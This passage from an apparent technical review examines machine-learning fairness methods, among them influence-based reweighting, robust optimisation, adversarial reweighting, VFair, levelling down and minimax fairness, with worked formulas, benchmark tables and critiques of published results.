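The reweighting method of Kamiran and Calders gives the same weight to all records with the same group and label. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, instead calculate a weight for each record. They use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one record counted slightly more or less.

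Suppose giving record A more weight would lower the gap by 3 units and raise the loss by 1. Giving record B less weight would lower both by 1. Making both changes would then lower the gap by 4 units and leave the loss unchanged. With thousands of records, a program can search for the combination of weights that reduces the gap most without raising the loss.

Li and Liu report that reweighting training examples using influence estimates improved equal opportunity without reducing accuracy on several tabular datasets. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement than equalized odds, so the result may not extend to other gaps between groups. The influence estimates are also reliable only for small changes in the weights, and closing a large gap may need changes whose effects they predict badly.

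A more recent method, *IFFair* (2025), chooses the weights to reduce the difference in influence between groups, with additional constraints to protect accuracy. In tests with two networks on seven datasets, it reports a better trade-off than earlier preprocessing methods for all 12 combinations of four fairness measures and three utility measures. This is a weaker claim than improving fairness with no loss of accuracy.

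### Robust optimisation without group labels

Organisations often don't have group labels. US lending rules, for example, generally forbid creditors from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex. Several methods are therefore designed to protect groups without using group labels in training.

They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. In machine learning, this becomes the aim of making the worst-served group's loss as low as possible. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, pursue it with distributionally robust optimisation. The user chooses α, the share of the population in the smallest group that needs protection, and the program minimises:

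C × √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Here ℓ is the loss on one record and η is a cut-off that the program searches for. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so records with a loss below η have no effect on training, and those above it count more the higher their loss. At η = 0.5, records with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 are ignored. A record with a loss of 1.2 gets 1.75 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.9, because their losses exceed η by 0.7 and 0.4.

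The result is an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the population, however the group is defined. The limit is tighter when losses differ mostly between groups than when they differ mostly within them.

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to stop a feedback loop in which a service works badly for a minority, minority users leave, and the next model has even less data about them. They tested autocomplete software on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English and collected 1,000 responses from online workers. In a simulation based on these responses, median satisfaction among the minority rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. The majority's figures fell slightly.

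They also call the method unsuitable for classifiers used in loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the records with high losses may not belong to groups that have suffered discrimination. COMPAS and Law School are close to two of these uses, yet later papers routinely test the method on both. Mislabelled records also have high losses, so the method can put most of its weight on errors in the data.

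### How robust optimisation produces a uniform classifier

If α is too small, the best solution is a uniform classifier, which gives everyone a score of about one half. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, proved this for the two most common classification losses.

Suppose ten people have identical features, and seven repay a loan while three default. A sensible classifier gives all ten a 70% chance of repaying. But the worst-case group may contain the three who default and only three who repay. Half of that group repays, so the score with the lowest loss for the group is 50%. If the minimum size for a protected group is 60% of the population or less, the classifier has to account for this group and gives all ten people a score of 50%.

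The general formula for the critical group size is:

critical size = 2 × average of min(p, 1 − p)

Here p is the true probability of a positive label given a person's features. The smaller of p and 1 − p is the chance that the best possible classifier is wrong about that person, so the critical size is twice the lowest possible error rate. That rate is unknown for the four datasets, but it cannot exceed the error rate of an ordinary classifier. Doubling the error rates given earlier therefore puts the critical size at most at about 30% on UCI Adult, 69% on COMPAS, 35% on CelebA ("attractive") and 19% on Law School.

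These are large groups. White defendants are about 40% of the COMPAS data and non-white students are 16% of the Law School data, so protecting either group in this way could well produce a uniform classifier. Hashimoto and colleagues' method protects every group above the chosen size, so the same limit applies to it. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) reports that the limit also applies to its objective for training a model across separate datasets without pooling them.

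Experiments by Martinez and colleagues agree with the theory. On UCI Adult, robust optimisation produced nearly uniform scores for groups smaller than about 30% of the data. When the worst-case group was 15% of the data, white high earners made up 45.3% of it and other white people 43.8%, compared with 21.4% and 64.2% of the full dataset. The two income classes were almost balanced in this group, as in the coin-toss example.

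They propose a version that gives every record at least a small weight, so that the classifier does not neglect people outside the worst-case group. With a minimum group size of 25%, its accuracy for white people on UCI Adult was 65.0%, compared with 57.4% for robust optimisation. Both are poor results. At 40%, both methods reached 80.2%. (They drew each answer at random according to the predicted probability, which lowers accuracy.)

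### Adversarial reweighting

One way to avoid the collapse is to restrict which groups the training program can consider. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to find kinds of records on which the classifier does badly. The adversary receives a record's features and label and produces a number f between 0 and 1. The record's weight is then:

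weight = 1 + n × f / (sum of f over all n records)

If f is 0.1 for three records and 0.9 for a fourth, the first three each get a weight of 1.33 and the fourth gets a weight of 4. The classifier and adversary take turns, with the classifier lowering the weighted loss and the adversary raising it. Every record has a weight of at least 1, so none drops out of training.

A simple adversary can single out records that share a visible feature, such as low-income applicants with a positive label, but not mislabelled records scattered at random through the data. This is probably why a linear adversary worked best in the experiments. Martinez and colleagues found that a large adversary usually moved the classifier towards uniform scores, because it could pick out individual mistakes.

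The table shows AUC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten runs, for all records and for the worst-served group. The robust optimisation results use the setting with the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | Baseline: all / worst | Robust optimisation: all / worst | Adversarial reweighting: all / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 89.8 / 86.7 | 89.9 / 86.9 | 90.7 / 88.1 |
| Law School | 81.3 / 79.0 | 70.9 / 68.3 | 82.3 / 79.8 |
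| COMPAS | 74.8 / 67.4 | 69.9 / 61.6 | 74.3 / 65.8 |

On UCI Adult and Law School, adversarial reweighting improved both the worst group's AUC and the overall AUC. It also did better than weighting records by the known size of their group. On COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues report no notable gain or loss, although the worst group's AUC fell by 1.6 points.

They attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to the difficulty of identifying groups from the other features. A linear model could predict race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on UCI Adult and 94% on Law School. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since about 86% of the people in UCI Adult are white and always guessing "white" would be nearly as accurate as the model. Some of the gain on UCI Adult may have little to do with groups. The adversary gave high weights to all high earners, including those the classifier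 already labeled correctly, and weighting a rare label more heavily helps a classifier predict it.

### How VFair works

Wang and colleagues designed VFair to make the loss similar for every training record, without using an adversary or a minimum group size. If every record has the same loss, every group has the same average loss, however the records are grouped.

They prove that the largest difference between groups' average losses is at most a constant times σ, the standard deviation of the losses. Their constant grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so on UCI Adult it is over a billion and the bound is useless in practice. A much better one is easy to derive. For two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the data:

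difference in average loss ≤ σ / √(p(1 − p))

Women make up 32.5% of UCI Adult, so the difference in average loss between men and women is at most 2.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. Reducing σ therefore limits this difference.

Making the losses similar is not enough, because a uniform classifier also does so. VFair therefore looks for the smallest spread among models with the lowest average loss:

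minimise σ subject to μ ≤ δ

Here μ is the average loss and δ is its lowest attainable value. Finding every model that meets this condition would take far too long, so VFair adjusts each training step instead:

new parameters = old parameters − γ(λ∇μ + ∇σ)

The step size is γ. The gradients ∇μ and ∇σ are the directions in which the average loss and the spread rise fastest, so subtracting them lowers both. Here λ weights the average loss, whereas in the penalty methods described earlier it weighted the gap. The program recalculates λ at every step as the larger of two lower limits.

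The first limit prevents the fairness objective from slowing progress on the average loss:

λ₁ = 1 − (∇μ · ∇σ) / ‖∇μ‖²

Suppose ∇μ is (2, 0) and ∇σ is (−1, 1). They partly conflict, because a step that lowers the spread would also raise the average loss. The formula gives λ₁ = 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, so the combined gradient is 1.5 × (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (2, 1). Its first component is the same as in ordinary training, and its second reduces the spread without affecting the average loss, for a small step.

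The second limit keeps the weights of all records from becoming negative. Wang and colleagues show that the combined gradient is the same as ordinary training with this weight on record i:

wᵢ = λ + (ℓᵢ − μ) / σ

A record with a loss far below average would have a negative weight if λ were small, and training would then try to make its prediction worse. Losses are never negative, so it is enough to require:

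λ₂ = μ / σ

The paper reverses the inequality in one step of this argument, but the limit is correct. When λ₂ is the larger limit, the weight simplifies to ℓᵢ/σ, so each record's weight is proportional to its loss. For losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the weights are 0.34, 1.02 and 2.72. VFair therefore resembles robust optimisation but is gentler, with no cut-off below which records are ignored. It shares robust optimisation's weakness of giving large weights to mislabelled records.

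Wang and colleagues tested the limits separately. With λ₁ alone, accuracy on Law School averaged only 45% and varied greatly between runs. With λ₂ alone, accuracy on COMPAS was 64.3%, 2.5 points lower than with both limits. Neither limit alone is therefore enough to prevent harm on every dataset.

The last step is to choose which epoch (one pass through the training data) to keep. Wang and colleagues train a baseline until its loss settles. Then, for each fairness method, they keep the epoch whose average loss is closest to the baseline's. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but also means that some of VFair's harmlessness comes from selecting the epoch. A model with the same loss as the baseline could still have a different accuracy.

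Wang and colleagues call their aim Rawlsian, but minimising spread differs slightly from Rawls's principle, which puts the worst-off group first. If one classifier is 80% accurate for one group and 90% for another, and a second is 75% accurate for both, the principle favours the first, while an objective based only on spread favours the second. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes Rawlsian fairness as helping the worst-off group but then defines it by the variance of the groups' results. VFair's limit on the average loss makes the difference less important but does not remove it.

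### VFair's results on the four datasets

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy gaps, not demographic parity or equalized odds gaps. As noted earlier, they define groups by two attributes at once. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 84.67% → 84.74% | 80.20% → 80.36% | 16.13 → 15.71 | 0.24 |
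| Law School | 85.59% → 85.40% | 74.49% → 75.25% | 12.08 → 11.00 | 0.32 |
| COMPAS | 66.70% → 66.80% | 63.20% → 63.86% | 7.15 → 6.25 | 0.10 |
| CelebA | 92.80% → 93.43% | 89.77% → 91.09% | 3.64 → 2.74 | not reported |

None of the three reported reductions reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. All four changes are in the right direction, so there may be a small real effect, but the published standard deviations rule out a large one on UCI Adult and COMPAS. The 95% interval for the change runs from a reduction of 1.2 points to an increase of 0.3 on UCI Adult, and from a reduction of 2.0 to an increase of 0.2 on COMPAS. The Law School interval is wider, from a reduction of 3.3 points to an increase of 1.1.

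The evidence that accuracy is unharmed has the same weakness. Law School accuracy fell by 0.19 points, which is not significant, but the interval includes a loss of almost a full point. A loss of that size would be large for this dataset, since closing a demographic parity gap lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in another study. The data may not be comparable, though. Predicting a pass for everyone in the usual dataset is 89% accurate, and Wang and colleagues' baseline is less accurate than that, so they probably used a different version or label.

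The baseline's accuracy gap varies more between training runs than VFair reduces it on average. The gap's standard deviation was 0.82 points on UCI Adult, 2.74 on Law School and 1.46 on COMPAS, while VFair's average reductions were 0.42, 1.08 and 0.90. Someone with group labels for a validation set could train ten baselines and, among the most accurate, keep the one with the smallest gap. This might work about as well, although some of the apparent gain would disappear on new data.

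The best result is on CelebA, where accuracy rose both overall and for the worst group. The improvement is clearer when utility is measured by F1-score, with the gap between groups falling from 19.39 points to 14.39 and the worst group's score rising from 70.17% to 75.70%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large image network has more good solutions available. The baseline may instead have been poorly tuned, since a method that only redistributes errors should not raise overall accuracy by 0.6 points. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without standard deviations for CelebA.

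Adversarial reweighting did no better in the same tests. On UCI Adult, its accuracy gap was 16.17 points, practically the same as the baseline's. This is consistent with the improvement in AUC that Lahoti and colleagues found, because a model can rank people better without moving any of them across the cut-off.

Methods with more information about groups reduced the gap much further. One that uses ordinary features as stand-ins for the sensitive attribute reduced the COMPAS gap to 2.64 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Another uses the group labels themselves to lower the worst group's loss, an approach called minimax fairness. Its results were:

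| Dataset | Accuracy: baseline → with group labels | Accuracy gap: baseline → with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 84.67% → 85.33% | 16.13 → 12.78 |
| Law School | 85.59% → 82.72% | 12.08 → 9.92 |
| COMPAS | 66.70% → 66.39% | 7.15 → 2.15 |

Overall accuracy does not fall on UCI Adult and falls only slightly on COMPAS. These figures have no standard deviations either, but the reductions in the accuracy gap are several times larger than VFair's on those two datasets. It therefore seems possible to narrow the gap on tabular data without lowering overall accuracy, and VFair is probably limited mainly by its lack of group labels.

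### Why flatter losses leave most decisions unchanged

VFair greatly reduced the variance of the prediction error on every dataset, from 0.156 to 0.019 on COMPAS. The accuracy gap hardly changed because accuracy depends only on whether a score is on the correct side of the cut-off.

Suppose five people have positive labels, and the loss is the usual −log(score). At a cut-off of 0.5, a loss below 0.69 means a correct prediction:

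| | Four people | Fifth person | Average loss | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | score 0.95, loss 0.05 | score 0.10, loss 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% |
| After | score 0.72, loss 0.33 | score 0.30, loss 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 80% |

The average loss is the same and the spread is less than half as large, but the fifth person is still misclassified. If that person belongs to a minority group, the group's accuracy has not improved.

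The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps also depend only on decisions, so flatter losses need not change them either. On UCI Adult, VFair and the baseline made the same prediction for 96.6% of people. Even if all the other predictions had changed in women's favour, the demographic parity gap would have narrowed by less than 11 points, and most studies find an initial gap of about 17 points. So VFair's small effect on accuracy is not evidence that closing either gap is harmless to accuracy. Wang and colleagues consider other group measures generally not meaningful for judging methods like theirs.

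A yes-or-no classifier that makes some mistakes also cannot be fair to every possible group. Its accuracy is 100% for the people it gets right and 0% for the people it gets wrong, so if those two sets count as groups, the gap is 100 points. A useful method has to restrict which groups matter, by size, visible features or demographic labels.

Wang and colleagues found clearer gains when the model's output was a number instead of a decision. They used the same datasets, but measured the squared difference between the score and the label, which is 0 or 1. In this table, errors are multiplied by 100, and the gap is the difference in average error between the best-served and worst-served groups:

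| Dataset | Average squared error | Gap in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 11.37 → 11.49 | 10.83 → 9.92 |
| Law School | 12.88 → 12.95 | 7.33 → 6.63 |
| COMPAS | 23.08 → 23.15 | 2.50 → 0.93 |

The gaps between groups fell by 8% to 63%, more than chance would explain, and the average error hardly changed. Squared error changes whenever a score changes, so flattening the losses affects it directly. On two datasets whose targets were originally numerical (crime rates and people's ages in photographs), the gap changed by no more than the variation between runs.

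The COMPAS reduction is less impressive than it looks, because moving scores a little closer to 0.5 can remove most of the gap without adding much error. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a squared error of exactly 25 and no gap, and the COMPAS baseline's error is only slightly lower, at 23.08. Robust optimisation moved the scores almost all the way to 0.5, with an error of 24.97 and a gap of 0.12.

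Wang and colleagues also divided the test sets at random into 4, 10 or 20 groups, a hundred times each. VFair usually had the smallest gaps in error between groups. But random groups differ only by chance, and reducing the spread of errors shrinks such differences. The test therefore provides little evidence about groups defined by sex or race, whose members may share a cause of high loss.

### Comparison with a well-tuned baseline

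Fairness gains that don't reduce accuracy are easier to find when the baseline is weak. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore tune the baseline much more thoroughly than most earlier studies did. Their benchmark covers seven image datasets, including CelebA with wavy hair as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute.

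They train many ordinary models with different settings and record the best accuracy for each group. The baseline is the model whose group accuracies are closest to those two best accuracies. If the best accuracies are 90% for group A and 84% for group B, a model with 89% and 83% is a better baseline than one with 90% and 79%, because it is 1.4 points away instead of 5. Choosing the baseline this way already uses the differences between similarly good models, before they apply any fairness method.

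Tan and colleagues also require that no group's performance fall below the baseline's, which is a stricter test than requiring no loss in overall performance. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline when accuracy was also counted. The choice of optimiser and learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups, while network depth mattered less.

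Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones, gave the most dependable improvement. It often reduced gaps between groups and raised accuracy together. It is not specifically a fairness method and needs no group labels for training. Like better tuning, it can help because an ordinary network may not yet be as accurate as the data allows, especially for the groups on which it performs worst.

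## Fairness gains that make a group worse off

Suppose a baseline classifier is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B. The accuracy gap closes if both groups end up at 90%, 85% or 80%. At 90%, group B gains 10 points and group A loses nothing. At 85%, group A loses 5 points and group B gains 5. At 80%, group A loses 10 points and group B gains nothing. This last case is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The accuracy gap is zero in all three cases, so reporting only the gap doesn't show which one occurred.

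Overall accuracy can also stay the same when one group loses accuracy. If group A has 100 people and group B has 900, the baseline correctly classifies about 90 people in group A and 720 in group B, or 81% overall. A new classifier that is 81% accurate for both groups closes the gap without changing overall accuracy, but group A loses 9 percentage points and group B gains only 1.

The stricter test that Tan and colleagues use would catch this, because it compares each group with itself:

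accuracy on group g (new classifier) ≥ accuracy on group g (baseline), for every group g

Only the first of the three ways to close the gap between 90% and 80% passes this test. A classifier can fail the test and still be worth using, for example if it lowers one group's accuracy by half a percentage point and raises another's by ten. The test also treats the baseline as the standard, so a group keeps any advantage it already has, deserved or not.

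### A penalty that hurt both groups on CelebA

Papers on fair image classifiers used to report overall accuracy and the gap between groups, but rarely each group's own results. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) measured results for men and women separately on CelebA. They trained a separate network for each attribute and averaged the results over 13 attributes, such as glasses, bangs and smiling.

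One of the methods they tested adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average score of men with a positive label − average score of women with a positive label)²

This penalty targets the equal opportunity gap. As Zietlow and colleagues raised λ, the gap shrank, but overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy both fell. Their detailed results for one version of the penalty were:

| | Baseline | With the penalty |
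|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.47% | 91.05% |
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.46% | 94.42% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.14% | 87.86% |
| Higher true-positive rate | 73.88% | 56.11% |
| Lower true-positive rate | 61.34% | 52.34% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 12.54 points | 3.77 points |

The true-positive rates fell for both sexes, by 18 points and 9 points, and the gap shrank because the higher rate fell further. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy was in the group that already had lower accuracy, so the accuracy gap widened from 4.3 points to 6.6. This would look like a good trade in a paper that reported only overall accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, because accuracy fell by 1.4 points and the gap shrank by more than two-thirds.

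Zietlow and colleagues compared seven published methods with their own baselines, and every method lowered worst-group accuracy, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Results for true-positive rates were better. Reweighting raised the lower of the two groups' rates from 57.1% to 59.7%, and a method with separate outputs for men and women raised both rates while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. The second method would be an improvement for both men and women in a task where missed positives matter most.

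### Why large networks are prone to this

Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from labels that the features do not determine. Bias (B) is error from a model that cannot fit the pattern even with plenty of data. Variance (V) is the extra error from having learned on one particular sample. The gap in error between groups A and B is then:

gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

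In a small model on tabular data, noise and bias account for most of the error, and both show up in the training records. A penalty calculated on those records therefore has something useful to measure. An image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which removes the bias. CelebA has only one label per image, so Zietlow and colleagues also count the noise as zero. That leaves:

gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

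Variance appears only on new images, so a penalty calculated on the training images does not measure this gap, which is what happened in Veldanda and colleagues' large networks.

Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the gap on new images may have shrunk because the penalty disturbed training, although they did not test this directly. A classifier that answers at random, or always gives the same answer, has no equal opportunity gap, so damaging a network can shrink it.

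### Generating more images of the worst-served group

If the trouble is poor generalisation, the natural remedy is more varied data. Zietlow and colleagues produced it with an image generator:

1. Convert each training photograph into a list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild it.
2. Choose a photograph and several of its nearest neighbours with the same label.
3. Pick a random point between their lists of numbers, generate a new photograph from it, and give it the same label.

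They combined this with adaptive sampling. After each training step, the program finds the group with the worst results on held-out images and generates more images of that group. It draws a fixed share of its training batches from the original data so generated images don't dominate training.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.14% to 90.36%, and overall accuracy from 92.47% to 92.56%. The gains were very small, and Zietlow and colleagues picked each network's best point during training using the same images as the final results. The lower of the groups' true-positive rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the equal opportunity gap widened from 12.5 points to 14.3. Adaptive sampling made almost no difference here, since generating images for everyone gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.35%.

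Ordinary data augmentation raised worst-group accuracy more than generated images did. Networks trained with no augmentation reached 89.15%, and adding generated images raised this to 89.63%. RandAugment, which picks the changes to each image at random, raised it to 90.17%, and the two together raised it to 90.33%. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend collecting more real photographs of the worst-served group, which a developer can do outside a benchmark.

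### Thirteen methods against a tuned baseline

RandAugment also did best in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, published in February 2026. The benchmark uses seven datasets: CelebA, two other sets of face photographs (UTKFace and FairFace), a set of photographs of people (Facet), two medical sets of skin images, and Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water and has no demographic groups. Tan and colleagues advise against relying on Waterbirds because many methods that improve results on it do not improve results for real groups of people.

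They tuned each method separately for each dataset, including the optimiser and learning rate, and used more than 10,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips. They chose models on validation images, preferring ones that improved results for both groups, and then repeated the check on test images. The table shows how often both groups came out ahead of the baseline in the test:

| Datasets passed, out of seven | Methods |
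|---|---|
| 7 | RandAugment |
| 4 | FSCL |
| 3 | Mixup, Bias Mimicking, LAFTR |
| 2 | Resampling, MCDP, DFR |
| 1 | Decoupled classifiers, GroupDRO, OxonFair (tested on six) |
| 0 | FIS, GapReg |

FSCL trains a network to give similar representations to people with the same label, regardless of group. LAFTR uses an adversary, and GapReg penalizes the gap.

Some of these passes are probably luck. If a method had no real effect, each group's result would be about equally likely to rise or fall. Both groups' results would rise on a quarter of the datasets if they varied independently, and on up to half if they varied together. A method with no effect would therefore pass on about two or three of the seven datasets. Passes can also disappear in testing, as they did for DFR, which passed on all seven datasets in validation but only two in testing.

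RandAugment's seven passes are much harder to attribute to chance, but it improved fairness only slightly. The accuracy gap shrank on only two of the seven datasets. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.76% to 83.89%, while the gap grew from 6.76 to 6.80 points. Equalized odds improved on four datasets and demographic parity on five, mostly by small amounts. RandAugment is the safest method in the benchmark, but it is not enough for a developer who needs to close a large gap.

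On CelebA, GapReg cut the accuracy gap to 5.90 points but made both groups worse off. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-served group and from 90.5% to 89.1% for the other. GapReg also improved equalized odds from 81.9 to 93.9, on a scale where 100 means no gap. Whether that improvement justifies losing about a point of accuracy depends on how the classifier is used.

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about a photograph without any training on the task. On CelebA, Google's Gemma 3 had an accuracy gap of 4.47 points, smaller than the baseline's, but its worst-group accuracy was only 72.2%. On UTKFace, the task is to identify a person's sex, and the groups are white people and everyone else. Gemma 3 was over 96% accurate for both groups, compared with about 92% to 94% for the baseline, and had a smaller gap. Bigger models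 were not reliably fairer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The case against equality by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down follows from how researchers define fairness. (Russell is also an author of the CelebA study.) Their argument can be put like this:

Premise 1: A group fairness measure requires the groups to be equal, but does not say at what level.

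Premise 2: Researchers choose the most accurate classifier that is equal enough.

Premise 3: Changing uncertain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have uncertain predictions.

The chosen classifier will usually make things worse for the better-off group, even when it could have helped the other group without this harm.

An earlier example illustrates the third premise. Two groups of 1,000 people started with a demographic parity gap of 40 points, and halving it by moving both cut-offs lowered accuracy by one point. That solution rejects 100 people in group A whom the baseline accepts. Lowering only group B's cut-off, to 0.30, would also halve the gap without rejecting anyone new, but would lower accuracy by two points. A program that maximises accuracy will therefore reject the 100 people.

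Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can find more of the missed cancers by labelling more Black patients with uncertain predictions as high-risk, though this also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains once further false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital could close it by labelling some white patients as low-risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

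The hospital example is levelling down in the plain sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use the term when the worse-off group gains, if the other group's loss was avoidable. On UCI Adult, they ran Agarwal and colleagues' reduction with three fairness measures, and each time one sex's rate rose while the other's fell. This is milder than the problem on CelebA, where true-positive rates fell for both groups. Baumann (2025) also identifies fairness constraints that leave certain subgroups significantly worse off, in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

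Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group instead of requiring equal rates. For example, at least 20% of each group must get positive predictions. Lowering the rate for men doesn't help meet the floor for women. On the UCI Adult training data, raising the floor increased women's rate until it reached men's, and then both rose together.

This loses more accuracy than ordinary demographic parity. In Han and colleagues' benchmark, about 25% of men and 8% of women received positive predictions. If 25% of women received positive predictions but only 11.4% have a high income, at least 13.6% of the predictions about women would be wrong. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network misclassified 8% of women, so overall accuracy would fall by at least 1.8 points. Predictions about women could still be more accurate than those about men, and Mittelstadt and colleagues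 found comparable or higher accuracy for women.

### The egalitarian reply

Philosophers have long raised levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then abolishing public housing is an improvement in at least one respect, because nobody has it any more. Strict egalitarians, who value only equality, have to call this an improvement overall, though Mittelstadt and colleagues report that few people hold this view. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down improves equality but makes things worse overall.

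Egalitarians can also defend levelling down by its effects. Inequality can cause servility and stigma, and some advantages should never have existed. American colleges have long spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most could not afford to raise women's funding to the same level, so some cuts to men's funding may be justified. Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

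But making groups equal by taking a benefit away from everyone can be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let this stand. Black residents were then formally equal but still had no public pool to use.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that these defences need a reason specific to the case, which researchers who enforce a fairness measure rarely give. Their reply is convincing for cancer screening, because finding cancer in one patient does not prevent finding it in another. It is weaker when a bank can fund only 1,000 loans or a law school has only 200 places. Raising one group's share then requires lowering another's, even under a minimum rate constraint.

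### Raising the worst-served group

Minimax group fairness drops equality as the target and makes the highest group error as low as possible:

minimise, over all classifiers h, the largest error_g(h) of any group g

Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro developed this approach in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), and Emily Diana and colleagues in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021). Both methods reweight and retrain. Adaptive sampling has the same aim but uses a single training run.

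Take four possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 80% |
| W | 88% | 84% |
| X | 85% | 84% |
| Y | 82% | 82% |

Minimizing only the gap between groups selects Y. Under the minimax objective, W and X both rank above Y because their worst-served group is at 84% instead of 82%. W and X tie, although W is better for group A and no worse for group B, so the objective needs a sensible tie-break. A classifier with 81% for both groups would also rank above the baseline, even though group A would lose 9 points and group B would gain only one. Minimax fairness rules out pure levelling down, but it does not limit how much the other groups can lose.

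Zietlow and colleagues measured such a loss on CelebA. They split the images into four groups, by sex and by whether the person had the attribute, and averaged over 32 attributes. Adaptive sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Since the worst-served group gained more than 6 points, the other groups must have lost more than 1.6 points on average. The targeting did matter with these finer groups, because generating images without adaptive sampling left the worst-served group at 61.8%. With adaptive sampling, the equal opportunity gap between men and women also fell, from 22.0 points to 12.3.

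The size of the loss varies. In Wang and colleagues' minimax results, it was larger on Law School and absent on UCI Adult.

Minimax training can also fail to improve accuracy for the worst-off group. GroupDRO lowers the loss of the worst group in the training data, but in Tan and colleagues' benchmark its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.5%, compared with 83.8% for the baseline. Memorising the training data may again be the reason. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging any method by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They warn against using the worst group's true-positive rate alone, because a classifier that always predicts yes has a true-positive rate of 100%.

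### Equalising and raising when decisions change people

A lender's decisions affect who can repay next time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare two aims a lender might have, from one round of lending to the next. An equalising lender minimises the difference between two groups' rejection rates, while a lender with what they call a Rawlsian aim minimises the higher of the two rates. Each lender balances its aim against its own losses, giving fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1.

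The simulation draws 500,000 applicants from US credit-score data, in which 88% are white and 12% Black. In one version, the lender earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 5/6, or 83%. Repaying raises a person's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a rejection lowers it by 50.

The lender expects to lose 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 units on a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. But the loan raises the applicant's score by 75 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2 = 30 points on average, so the next loan may be profitable. If the lender rejects the applicant, it avoids the small loss now but forgoes this expected improvement.

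The Rawlsian lender accepts more Black applicants and leaves the cut-off for white applicants almost unchanged, at a score of about 600. In this simulation, for every λ below about 0.19, some higher value left both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off after the scores had changed, and at least one of them better off. The equalising lender also accepts more Black applicants, but at a λ of about 0.4 it raises the cut-off for white applicants to 700, so it turns away many people who would have repaid and improved their scores. Its later losses were lowest at λ = 0, which puts no weight on fairness.

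The theory behind the simulation is more general. Raising the worst-off group benefits the lender if accepting people at the break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than rejecting them would. Equalising benefits the lender only if, in addition, the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case where a lender's accuracy rises because applicants become less likely to repay. They assumed that credit scores never improve and that a default lowers them by 150 points. Accepting more Black applicants then led to more defaults and lower scores, which made it easier for the lender to reject those people correctly the next time. A lender whose loss counted only the loans it made gained nothing from this. The model covers a single round of decisions, and its results depend on how much a loan is assumed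 to raise or lower a borrower's score.

### Meta's ad delivery

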